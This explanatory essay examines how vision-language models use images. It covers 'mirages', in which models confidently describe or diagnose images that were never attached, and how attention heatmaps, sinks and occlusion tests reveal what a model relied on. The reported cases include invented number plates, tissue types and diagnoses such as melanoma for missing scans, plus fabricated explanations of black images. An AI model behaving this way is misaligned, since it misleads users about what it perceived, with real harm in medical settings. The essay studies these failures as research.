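When a model answers a question about a kitchen photograph with "That mug has a chip in it", its words may refer to the mug because of a link between the mug and the model. That link has to run through the photograph, so the photograph must affect the answer. Philosophers who also require conscious experience or object segmentation would still require this effect. Only someone who thinks the model borrows its reference from other people's words can drop the requirement. Researchers can test for the effect by removing the photograph or replacing it with another.

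### Questions about missing images

In *Mirage*, a Stanford study from March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues asked commercial models 200 questions about images without attaching any images. The question set, called Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, from medicine to art. One question asks what type of fracture is visible in a chest X-ray. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. All of these models came out in 2025, so the results may not hold for the companies' later models.

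When asked about images they had not been given, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average, instead of replying that there was no image. Gemini 3 Pro reported the text of a Texas number plate and a count of exactly ninety-eight people in a crowd. Asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

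The wording of the prompt mattered a lot. When the prompt also told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most of them produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Responses from the companies' ordinary chat interfaces mentioned the missing image more often than responses from the programming interfaces, but this difference disappeared when the prompt included the line "Number of attachments: 1". Asadi and colleagues used a similar line, which implied that an image was attached, when they asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. Diseases outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined, and common diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma.

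The 60% figure depends on what counts as a mirage. GPT-5 judged the responses and counted each one as a mirage unless it mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, so a confident answer that described nothing visual would count too. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave the same judging instructions to a smaller model and compared its verdicts with human labels. The smaller model caught 96% of the mirages, but people agreed with only 48% of its mirage verdicts. The error on Phantom-0 may be smaller, because their test used blank and mismatched images, and a judge that reads only the response can mistake an honest description of the wrong picture for a mirage.

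Later tests have also found high mirage rates. In June 2026, *Detect Before You Leap*, by Miah, Haque and colleagues, reported rates of 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 models on 19,004 samples. In October, Ahmed and colleagues found rates of 45% to 88% for ten open models given a blank image or the wrong one. They used a second judge that also read a description of the image the model had received, but this judge overcounted mirages too. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the rate fell from 45% with 7 billion parameters to 28% with 72 billion.

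### The mirage score

A model can invent an image and still answer correctly. To measure how often this happens, Asadi and colleagues ran four of the models on six benchmarks with and without the images. They define the mirage score as accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. A model that gets 60% of the questions right with images and 45% without has a score of 45/60, or 0.75. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and the averages for single benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

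This score does not correct for guessing. If every question has four options, a model that picks at random gets 25% right with or without images. Subtracting 25 points from both figures leaves 20 points above chance without images and 35 with them, so the corrected score is 20/35, or 0.57. The images then account for 43% of the model's accuracy above chance, rather than 25% of its total accuracy.

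The correction can make a bigger difference than this. Asadi and colleagues also report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 microscopy questions with options A to E. If chance is 20%, the correction changes the scores for two of these models as follows.

| Case | With images | Without images | Chance | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
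|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 60% | 45% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA | 61.5% | 43.8% | 20% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro on MicroVQA | 68.8% | 32.1% | 20% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

The last row also conflicts with one of the study's main claims, that on every benchmark each model's accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% without images, and adding them raised its score by almost 37 points. The counts may come from a run with a different prompt, since Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised this model's accuracy without images. Even so, we still need to explain why GPT-5.1 does far better than chance on microscopy questions without the images.

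### What the questions give away

One explanation is that the models make good guesses from the text. Asadi and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asking for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of the 30 academic subjects, better in five and the same in two. They suggest that a model that behaves as though it had an image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when asked to guess.

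That may be right, but the instruction to guess could also lower accuracy by making the model more cautious or changing how it reasons. Benchmark designers often ask a model to guess to find the questions that don't need an image. Either way, the result means this check will miss some of them.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only model, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of chest X-ray questions, without the X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, it beat all the commercial models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

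The model had never seen an X-ray, but it had learned how the people and programs behind ReXVQA write questions and wrong options. The radiologists had no chance to study these patterns, so the model's score doesn't mean it reads X-rays better than they do. A high score on this benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model reads X-rays, but this doesn't show that the commercial models ignored the X-rays they received.

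To make benchmarks fairer, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its image. This removed 77% of MicroVQA and about three quarters of two other benchmarks. Some of those questions must have been removed because of lucky guesses. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one is right 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions with the images, which is below chance. The filter may have kept questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the new scores as absolute measures.

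### Why training allows it

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Training minimises a loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the correct answer. They compare the best possible model that reads the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The difference between their losses is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and A, Q and V are the answer, the question and the image. The difference is the information the image adds about the answer for someone who already knows the question.

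Suppose the training data contain many photographs with the question "Is any mug chipped?", and the answer is "yes" for 95% of them because people tend to photograph damaged mugs. Every photograph shows clearly whether a mug is chipped. A model that ignores the photographs and gives "yes" a probability of 95% has an average loss only 0.29 bits higher than a model that reads them perfectly. If half the answers were "yes", ignoring the photographs would raise the loss by a full bit. Training therefore does little to make a model use the image when the question makes the answer predictable. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so training never penalises the model for describing an image that isn't there.

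This result applies to ideal models and doesn't establish which solution a real model will learn. An experiment with Qwen2.5-VL-7B supports the second part of the explanation. Further training on questions with their correct images raised the model's mirage rate from 45% to 96%. Training that included blank and wrong images, with refusal as the correct answer for those images, lowered the rate to 6%. But the model then declined to answer 22% of the questions that had the right image, up from under 2%.

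### Thinning out or blacking out the image

A model's answers can depend heavily on the image. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. The models scored 94% to 98% with the image and 50% to 57% without it, where chance is 50%. A model that fell from 96% to 50% would still have an uncorrected mirage score of 0.52, even though it did no better than chance without the image.

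However, when Lan and colleagues randomly deleted 75% of the image tokens, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only about 3% of their accuracy, and the accuracy of two larger models did not decline steadily as more tokens were deleted. Lan and colleagues point out that this may be partly because the vision encoder has already mixed information between patches. When they blacked out 75% of the image before it reached the encoder, accuracy fell further, to between 76% and 81%.

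Object size probably matters too. In Gemma 3, a mug 150 pixels across touches between nine and sixteen image tokens. If each token has a 75% chance of deletion, the chance of losing every token on the mug is about 8% for nine tokens and about 1% for sixteen. A ten-pixel chip that falls within one token has a 75% chance of being lost. A model could therefore pass POPE with a quarter of its image tokens and still be unable to tell which mug has the chip.

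Lan and colleagues also offered the models "unknown" as a third answer. When noise replaced three quarters of the image, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" 81% of the time and Gemma 3 12B 78%. Neither model ever chose it when there was no image at all. Apparently these two models can recognise when an image is too noisy to use, but not when it is missing.

Another test replaces the image with a black one. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task*, Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef (2025) asked Llama 3.2 11B Vision whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. The model was right 44.5% of the time with the real images and 36.0% of the time with black ones. They call this difference quite small and conclude that the model makes only limited use of the image.

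The figures also fit a different reading, in which the model was poor at the task but most of its small success depended on the pictures. With the original pictures, the model scored only 11 points above the chance level of 33.3%, and black images removed about three quarters of that margin. The rest may not reflect any skill, because with black images the model answered that the picture supported the sentence 84% of the time, and giving that answer every time would have scored 35.4%.

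Its explanations are more worrying. For the sentence "2 basketball players", its explanation was that the black image showed two people in basketball jerseys. For a sentence about a man washing dishes, it described a person at a sink. Explanations for black images scored about as high as those for real images on an automatic measure of similarity to human explanations. A plausible visual explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model used the image.

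### Swapping the image

In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models reason about a figure, such as a geometry diagram. They then added a sentence like "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning and at the same moment replaced the figure with a similar one that had a different correct answer. They made 800 such pairs and tested 15 open models, leaving out closed models because those don't allow this kind of intervention.

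All 15 models did much worse after the swap. The largest, a "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters, got 88.8% right in ordinary use and 34.1% after a swap. Thinking models, which developers train to reason at length before answering, usually lost more accuracy than the standard versions. Each model did about equally well on the old and new figures when given them separately, so the new figures didn't cause the drop by being harder. The added sentence was also realistic, since the models often write such sentences unprompted.

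When the user sent a new message asking it to look again, the largest model recovered to 85.4%. It already had the new figure and could read it, but saying it would check the figure was not enough to make it do so. It did worse when the researchers kept more of its earlier reasoning.

Shi and colleagues say the wrong answers tend to fit the original figure. If so, the model used an image the first time and then relied on its own description of it. This resembles the chatbot that keeps warning a user about a chip in one mug after she has picked up another. The model's later sentences may still be about the first figure, even when they include a claim to be looking at the second.

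Removing an image tests something different from swapping it. If accuracy falls to chance when the images are removed, the answers depended on something in them, though perhaps only on the general scene. If accuracy stays the same, the text was enough to answer the questions. The model may still use the image when it has one, just as a person who remembers that her mug is chipped can still see the chip.

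A swap test keeps the question the same and changes what the picture shows. Suppose the left mug is chipped in one photograph and the right mug in the other. If the model's answer changes to match, it depends on some difference between the two photographs. If the answer stays the same, the model did not use that difference this time. Lan and colleagues ran a similar test, replacing the object the question asked about with an unrelated one. The models still claimed to see the original object between 27% and 63% of the time.

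Neither test shows which part of the picture mattered. Finding that out requires changing particular regions. A swap also can't distinguish between two mugs that look the same, since the answer should not change.

### Mirages with the image present

A model might also ignore an image it has been given. This is harder to detect, because an answer read off a scan and a guessed answer can be word for word the same. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of the difference inside open models. They first labelled answers as mirages or not by asking each question with and without its image.

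An answer is mirage-like if the model gives the same answer with and without the image, in very similar words. It is non-mirage-like if, without the image, the model says it can't answer or is unsure. This classification leaves out cases where the model confidently gives two different answers, since the image might have informed the model's answer or only led it to make up a different one.

These labels are only a proxy for whether the model used the image. Suppose a chest X-ray shows healthy lungs. A model might use the X-ray to answer "no abnormality", and give the same answer without the X-ray because that is the most likely answer. The label would wrongly count the answer given with the X-ray as a mirage. The opposite error is also possible, because a model that reports that an image is missing may still not use one that is provided.

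Ben-Levi and colleagues then trained probes to predict the labels from the models' activations while the image was present. To keep the probes from just learning which topics produce mirages, they used rephrased versions of one question about one image, where some versions had produced a mirage and others had not. Linear probes on the residual stream were right between 57% and 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. A classifier given only the text of the responses did worse, but in one case by less than two percentage points.

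Probes on the *difference* between the activations with and without the image did much better, reaching 97% in one setting. But such a probe could succeed largely by detecting how similar the two responses are, because the label depends on that similarity and the activations partly reflect the responses' words.

They suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. With a *textual bias*, the model answers from the wording of the question and ignores the image. With a *spurious image*, it builds an internal representation of something that isn't there and answers from that. Their evidence is that probes worked best on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions whose text contains few clues to the answer. They present this as a hypothesis because they found correlations and did not change the activations to see whether the answers changed.

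### "The nodule in this scan"

Suppose a user asks about a chest scan but the upload fails, and the model replies, "The nodule in this scan is in the left lung." The user's own words "this scan" refer to the scan she has. If a chatbot can use a user's phrase "that mug" to refer to the same mug, the model can use "this scan" to refer to her scan. "The nodule in this scan" then describes whatever nodule the scan shows. If it shows exactly one nodule, and that nodule is in the left lung, the model has said something true about it.

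In a Phantom-0 question, the user has not picked out a scan, so the model has no reference to take over from the user. "This scan" and "the nodule in this scan" both refer to nothing. When GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, they weren't disagreeing about a slide, because there was no slide.

Even if the model has a spurious image, that doesn't mean it is referring to the image. Someone who hallucinates a raccoon and says "that raccoon is wounded" doesn't mean that her hallucination is wounded, and neither Evans nor Burge takes her to be thinking about the hallucination. They disagree about what she does think, but their dispute could extend to the model only if it has thoughts at all, and a spurious image would not establish that.

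Even if the user whose upload failed does have a nodule in her left lung, as the model said, there was no information link between the nodule and the answer. If the nodule had been in the right lung, the model would have received the same input and been just as likely to answer "left". The guesses of the blindsighted patient D.B., by contrast, did depend on where the lights were.

Some correct guesses depend on the object indirectly. Whoever wrote a benchmark question had usually seen the scan, and the wording may hint at what it shows. If a user asks how large the nodule is, she has already told the model that there is one. A model that picks up such hints has some information that comes from the nodule, but only through someone else's words. This could be enough for borrowed reference, but the model hasn't perceived the nodule, even if its answer begins "the image shows".

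A mix-up of scans is harder to classify. Suppose the hospital's software sends the model another patient's scan, and the model correctly reports the nodule it shows. The user's "this scan" refers to her own scan, and the model's reply may inherit that reference, but the information in the reply comes from the other patient's scan. Kaplan's speaker, who points at one picture with another in mind, likewise refers to one thing using information from another. Ahmed and colleagues found mix-ups of images the hardest cases to train away. After their full training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages for 0.4% of blank images but for 24% of incorrect images of the expected kind.

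## What attention weights show about where a model looks

Replacing a photograph can show that a model's answer depends on it, but not which part of it mattered. To find that part, people often draw a heatmap of the model's attention weights over the picture. But a heatmap depends heavily on choices made in drawing it, and a bright spot may have had little effect on the answer. If the heatmap is bright around a chipped mug as the model writes "that mug has a chip in it", that is not enough to show that the model was looking at the mug, or that this is why "that mug" refers to it.

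### From weights to a heatmap

To draw a heatmap, a researcher picks a word in the question or answer and reads off the weight of each image token in that word's update. She arranges the weights on the grid of patches, stretches the grid over the photograph and colours each patch by its weight. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model common in this research, has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, so each word has 1,024 possible heatmaps.

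Most researchers combine attention weights across heads, layers or words. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) averages them over the heads in a layer and the words of the answer, which leaves one heatmap per layer. *InCue* (Wu, Yu and Latecki, 2026) pools layers 15 to 26 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and uses the words before the answer, including the question. Attention rollout multiplies the weights of successive layers to estimate how much of each input token reaches the last layer.

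Averaging can hide the most useful head. Suppose two heads distribute their weight over four parts of the kitchen photograph like this:

| | Chipped mug | Intact mug | Table | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Head B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.475 |

Head A concentrates on the chipped mug, but the averaged heatmap is brightest on the wall, where head B concentrates. If the wall's value vector in head B is close to zero, head B adds almost nothing to the update, so the brightest region contributes the least to it.

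Heatmaps also usually show how the weight on the image is divided, but not how much weight the image gets compared with the text. If half of the image's weight falls on the chipped mug, the map looks the same whether the image tokens together receive 5% of the total weight or 90%.

Where attention falls also depends on the layer. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) finds that shallow layers attend mainly to text, while deep layers attend to small regions that contain the evidence for the answer. In LLaVA-1.5, Mann and colleagues found that attention over the image sharpens abruptly at layer 2, changes little for about 28 layers and spreads out again at the end. These findings are compatible, because attention can be sharp without being in the right place. In Qwen2-VL, unlike LLaVA-1.5, attention sharpens a second time at layers 17 and 25.

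A heatmap for one word can also miss information that reaches the answer indirectly. The words of the question take in information from the image tokens, and the answer can then draw on those words. The answer may therefore depend on the chip even if the answer word's attention weights on that part of the image are low.

### The dispute of 2019

Before vision-language models were common, researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed that a text model could make the same prediction with very different attention weights. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith found that attention weights are only a noisy guide to which inputs matter. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what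 one means by the word.

Their reply has some force. The actual weights may have contributed to a prediction even though other weights would have produced the same one, just as the person at the table may have found the chip by looking even though she could have found it with her finger. Serrano and Smith's result is harder to dismiss, because it concerns how well a model's actual weights predict the effect of its inputs.

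### Attention sinks

In vision-language models, some of the heaviest attention weights fall on parts of the picture unrelated to the word in question. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that LLaVA-1.5-7B gives heavy weight to the same few irrelevant image tokens whether the word is "knife" or "cup". These tokens, which they call visual attention sinks, are mostly in the background.

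Kang and colleagues identify sinks by looking inside the token's vector x, where one or two entries are enormous. They compute

φ(x) = max |x_d| / √(mean of the squared entries of x)

where the maximum covers only a few fixed positions d. For LLaVA-1.5-7B these are positions 1415 and 2533 of 4,096. If all the entries were the same size, φ would be 1. Kang and colleagues count a token as a sink when φ is at least 20, which means that a single entry makes up about a tenth of the vector's squared length (20²/4,096). The token that marks the start of a text has huge entries in the same positions, and it is a well-known sink in ordinary language models. They conclude that vision-language models inherit the mechanism from the language models inside them.

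When Kang and colleagues blocked the text tokens from attending to the visual sinks, performance hardly changed, but blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it significantly. They also found that the sinks added much less to the residual stream of the text tokens than other image tokens did. A visual sink therefore has a large attention weight but contributes almost nothing. The softmax may encourage this, since a head's weights have to sum to one even when nothing in the picture is relevant.

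Kang and colleagues then tried to use the wasted weight. In heads that seemed to focus on the image, they moved 60% of the weight on sinks to other image tokens, which raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE, the benchmark of questions about whether an object is present, from 84.8% to 85.9%. When they did the same in every head, the model could no longer generate answers and scored zero. Weight on a sink may be harmless because it brings in so little information, whereas moving it to another token brings in information that can interfere with a head's normal work.

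Attention sinks can make a heatmap worse than chance at locating an object. In *AnswerMap* (2026), Qwen3-VL-4B's best attention layer scored 0.38 at marking the spot the model itself pointed to, where chance is 0.5. The paper attributes the low score to sinks.

### Heads that find the object

Individual attention heads can do much better than the average. In another 2025 paper, Kang and colleagues argue that a vision-language model needs only a few of its heads for visual grounding, the task of finding the thing a phrase describes.

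Their study of sinks suggests a way to look for such heads without labelling objects. For each head, they divide the weight on non-sink image tokens by the weight on all image tokens. If the wall in the kitchen photograph is a sink, head A scores 0.90 and head B 0.15. They first discard heads that give the image less than 0.2 of their total weight, since a high ratio means little if the head barely uses the image. In their examples, heads with high scores focus on the object in the question, such as a skateboard or a red coat, while heads with low scores have vague, scattered patterns.

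Removing attention heads can show whether a model depends on them. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) removes the heads that contribute most to a model's handling of images. A judge model accepted 83% of the captions before the removal, 78% after ten heads were removed and 66% after twenty. Attention also spread out over the image. These results are evidence that the captions depended on those heads, but not that the heads had located any particular object.

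If a researcher chooses heads because they locate labelled objects, those heads may be good object detectors, but the model's answer could still have come through other heads. The view that an unconscious link is enough for reference requires a mechanism like a head that reliably singles out the chipped mug. But that head can't help explain what "that mug" refers to if its output doesn't affect the model's words.

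### Does focused attention predict a right answer?

When an attention map shows a small bright spot on a chipped mug, whether the model's answer is likely to be right and whether it came from that spot are separate questions, though people often confuse them. A model could use the chipped rim and misread it. It could also correctly answer "Is this a kitchen?" with its attention spread across the picture.

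Mann and colleagues tested whether focused attention predicts a correct answer in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They pooled 3,090 items: 1,000 POPE questions, 90 open-ended questions, and 2,000 on counting and spatial relations. For each attention heatmap, they kept the patches that held the top 30% of the attention and counted the separate clusters they formed. They also computed the heatmap's entropy, which is low when a few patches hold most of the weight.

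Neither the number of clusters nor entropy predicted whether the answer was right. Their correlations with correctness were 0.001 (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 (−0.047 to 0.024), respectively. Even a correlation of −0.047 would mean that entropy accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in correctness. A classifier trained on 11 features of the attention maps did little better than chance, at 52% to 55%.

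The result concerns how concentrated attention is, not whether it falls on the right object. The measures don't exclude attention sinks, so a map concentrated on a few patches of wall would count as well focused. Pooling different types of question may also hide real effects. LLaVA's attention was scattered in about 22% of the cases it got right, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day. Scattered attention doesn't hurt on those questions, but it might when the question is about a small chip.

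Attention maps contain some information about correctness. Mann and colleagues trained a larger network on the maps from all 32 of LLaVA's layers, and it reached an AUROC of 0.725 on POPE. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Probes on LLaVA's residual stream did much better, reaching 0.956. Residual stream probes reached 0.971 for Qwen2-VL but only 0.738 for PaliGemma.

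The high scores don't extend to every benchmark. A companion paper, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), reports probe scores between 0.72 and 0.85 on two other sets of questions. On both, PaliGemma's own confidence in its answer was a better guide than the probe. The paper also gives the same three scores for the 90 open-ended questions as for POPE, which looks like a mistake, so the POPE scores are safer to cite.

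Even with a perfect probe of this kind, a user would learn only whether to trust the answer, not whether it came from the mug, the wall or the wording of her question.

### Does attention mark the used region?

To find out whether a model uses the region it attends to, researchers have to change that region. Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of image patches that received the most attention, and accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. They conclude that attention is causally necessary for extracting features from the image, even though the shape of the attention map doesn't predict whether the model answers correctly.

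The drop in accuracy shows that the masked patches, or the damage done by masking them, affected some answers. It does not show that the most attended patches mattered more than others. Hiding almost a third of any photograph could lower accuracy, and *Where Reliability Lives* has random controls for neurons but reports no test that masks an equally large random set of patches. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the drop came from hiding the most attended patches in particular.

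*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) trains a model with a "visual grounder", a component that finds the parts of the image needed for each step of reasoning. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, masking the regions the grounder attended to hurt performance far more than masking the same number of random regions. This is strong evidence that the grounder's attention shows which regions the model relies on, but not that ordinary attention weights do so in a model without such training.

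Training can also change how much the heavily weighted patches matter. *NAS-PO* (2026) removes the most attended 15% of patches and, separately, the least attended 15%, and compares how often the answer changes. The difference between the two rates was more than twice as large for a model trained with the paper's method, which rewards better use of the image, as for one trained with GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning. However, the least attended patches are a weaker control than random ones, because if they are mostly blank wall, removing them would change few answers anyway.

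| Study | What the researchers removed | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Visual sinks | Same number of random tokens | Little effect; random tokens mattered more |
| Mann and colleagues | Most attended 30% of patches | None reported | Accuracy down 8.2 and 11.3 points |
| *Decompose, Look, and Reason* | Regions its trained grounder attends to | Same number of random regions | Accuracy down 47.3 points, against 6.1 for random regions |
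| *NAS-PO* | Most attended 15% of patches | Least attended 15% | Difference in answer changes of 0.31, against 0.13 with GRPO |

These results show that more attention weight does not always mean more influence, since sinks have heavy weights but matter less than random tokens. They also show that attention sometimes marks the region the model uses. In the V\* test, the random mask lowered the score by 6.1 points. A similar effect in Mann and colleagues' test would account for more than half of either drop, but the tasks and mask sizes differ too much to assume the same figure applies.

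### The right place and the wrong answer

A model can attend to the right object and still get the answer wrong. In one of Mann and colleagues' examples, PaliGemma is asked whether a dog on a surfboard is wearing a collar. The dog is wearing a bright red one, and the model's attention forms a single tight spot on the dog, but the model answers "no". In another, LLaVA's attention forms three separate clusters for a picture of three baseball players, but the model answers "four" with 92% confidence. Mann and colleagues also examined 100 of LLaVA's wrong answers on POPE, and in about 15 of them the model's attention was sharply focused on the relevant object.

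According to *Seeing but Not Believing*, this happens in all the major families of vision-language models. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes similar cases, in which the model attends to the right region but its text gives the object the wrong attribute. The paper interprets these cases as rationalisation, where the model makes up a plausible account that overrides the evidence it attends to.

A heatmap can't show that the model had good evidence of the collar and overrode it. A high attention weight on the dog's neck means that the model drew on the token there, but the token may not have represented the collar clearly enough for the model to recognise it. Small objects are especially likely to lose detail in the vision encoder.

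Wu and colleagues tested whether lost detail was the problem. They enlarged the region containing the evidence and gave it to Qwen2.5-VL-7B as an extra image. This helped a lot on V\*, but cutting the region from the original high-resolution picture helped only 0.5% more than cutting it from the reduced version the model had already received. They then gave LLaVA-1.5-7B a second copy of the region's existing tokens, with no new image. Accuracy rose by 12.1%, compared with 2.3% when they copied the same number of tokens from the whole image.

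So in some of these cases the model already had the evidence but made too little use of it. Wu and colleagues got a similar gain by directly increasing attention to the region's tokens. This problem can be easy to miss in a heatmap, because the right region may be the brightest part of the picture and still have too little weight, relative to the rest of the sequence, to determine the answer.

Another of their experiments shows that a map can find the right region even when it is computed from something unrelated to the answer. They started with a method that marks the parts of an image where a small change would most affect the model's uncertainty about its answer. When they replaced the uncertainty with a random mixture of the model's output scores, which has no connection to any particular answer, the new maps were just as good at choosing regions to enlarge. These are gradient maps, but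 the same caution applies to attention maps. A map that highlights the chipped mug may only reflect that the mug stands out, or that the question mentions it.

A model that answers wrongly about an object may still have referred to it. A person who looks at the chipped mug in bad light and says "that mug is fine" has said something false about that mug. Raftopoulos and Müller allow a perceptual demonstrative to refer to an object whose colour or shape the speaker gets wrong. If a model's "no" depends on what is around the dog's neck, the answer may be a mistake about that dog, but if the model would have said "no" whatever was there, the bright spot gives us little reason to think the answer is about that dog.

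### Differences between questions

A single score for a model can also hide differences between questions. *AnswerMap* summarises *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* (Song and colleagues, 2026) as finding that how faithfully attention reflects the basis of an answer varies with the input, and that often no single attended region is necessary for the answer.

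A heatmap can correctly show that a model attends to a region even when removing that region doesn't change the answer. If a user asks whether a photograph shows a kitchen, the model may attend to the stove, the sink and the mugs. Removing any one of them leaves enough evidence for "yes", so each removal seems to show that the region didn't matter. But if the user asks which mug is chipped, the damaged rim may be the only useful evidence, and hiding it should change the answer.

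It is hard to tell which objects a model used when more than one supports the same answer. If a model is asked "Is any mug chipped?" about an image with two chipped mugs, its answer should stay "yes" when a researcher hides either one, even if the model used both. An attention heatmap with both mugs highlighted would look the same whether the model had used both, used only one, or answered "yes" because people who ask this question usually have a chipped mug.

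## How to test a claim about which part of an image a model used

Suppose an image shows two chipped mugs. A researcher can test whether a model's answer depends on one of them by changing that mug in the image or by blocking the information the model gets from it. But the result can mislead if she has nothing to compare it with, or if the other mug supports the same answer.

### Stating the claim and predicting the result

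A testable claim about which part of an image a model used must imply what would happen if that part were different. "The model looked at the mug" doesn't, so no test could show it to be false. Suppose instead the claim is that the model answers "the left one" to "Which mug is chipped?" because of the damage to the left mug's rim. Then retouching the rim should change the answer, and retouching an equal area of the table should not.

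A claim about which part of an image a model used has to specify the question the model was answering, because the part it uses varies with the question. The method in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) finds the smallest set of pixels from which an image classifier still recognises a given class. In a photograph of a sundae, the pixels for "ice cream" were on the white scoop at the bottom of the glass, and those for "chocolate sauce" were on the brown drizzle over the top.

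The researcher then chooses an intervention and predicts its effect before running it. Suppose she has 200 photographs of two mugs, one of them chipped, and the model correctly identifies the chipped mug in every one. She plans to cover the chipped rim. If the answers depend entirely on the rim, about half of them should change, since a model that has to guess will still pick the right mug half the time. As a control, she will cover an equally large patch of table.

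Covering the rim changes 90 answers (45%) and covering the table changes 12 (6%), so the effect is 39 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The 45% is close to the most this test could show, but without the prediction it might have looked like weak dependence.

A tester can also record the probability the model assigns to its answer, which may change even when the answer stays the same. *Map the Flow* (2025) reports such changes relative to the original probability, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.60 is (0.60 − 0.95)/0.95, or about −37%.

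### Deletion: is the region necessary?

In a deletion test, the researcher removes a region of the image and checks whether the model's answer changes. If it does, the region was necessary for the original answer, given the rest of the picture. Occlusion is a systematic form of deletion in which the researcher covers one cell of a grid at a time and makes a heatmap of how much covering each cell lowers the answer's probability. An 8 by 8 grid takes 65 runs, one for the intact picture and one for each cell.

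Researchers can also overwrite image tokens after the vision encoder has produced them, as Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) did with LLaVA-1.5 in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*. They first discarded every picture in which the model still named the object after noise had covered it, because the model was evidently guessing from the scene. In the remaining pictures, they replaced the object's tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 33 of the 576 tokens, with an average token computed from 50,000 other pictures. The model then gave wrong answers to 87% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Replacing 40 random tokens changed none of those answers, and replacing the 40 that a gradient method rated most influential made 50% of them wrong.

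Replacing only the tokens directly on the object, about 13 on average, made just 33% of the answers wrong. The encoder mixes information between patches, so some information about the object is probably stored in the tokens next to it. But replacing a wider border of tokens also removes more of the surroundings, which may explain part of the increase in wrong answers.

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, found a similar pattern in two LLaVA models and InternVL3.5-8B. Replacing the object's tokens, about 8% of the total, lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy at naming objects from 58% to 19%, while replacing the same number of random tokens lowered it only to 57%. They too kept only pictures in which the models stopped reporting the object once it was gone. Both studies therefore show where the information about an object is when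 a model depends on that object, but not how often models depend on the objects they mention.

### Isolation: is the region sufficient?

Isolation, the reverse of deletion, keeps one region and hides everything else. If the model still gives the same answer, the region is sufficient. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) found that an image classifier could confidently recognise the subject of 80% of the photographs in a standard test set from a fifth of the picture or less. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) counts a region as sufficient if the classifier keeps at least 90% of its original confidence. Many pictures contain several such regions.

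*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) uses an image of several seals to show that the two tests can pick out regions of very different sizes. A small region containing part of one seal's face was enough for the classifier to label the image "seal" with over 90% confidence. To prevent that label, they had to remove a much larger region containing all the evidence of seals.

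The same happens in a photograph with two chipped mugs, if the model can recognise either chip. The table shows how such a model would answer two questions.

| What the model sees | "Is any mug chipped?" | "Are two mugs chipped?" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | Yes | Yes |
| Left mug hidden | Yes | No |
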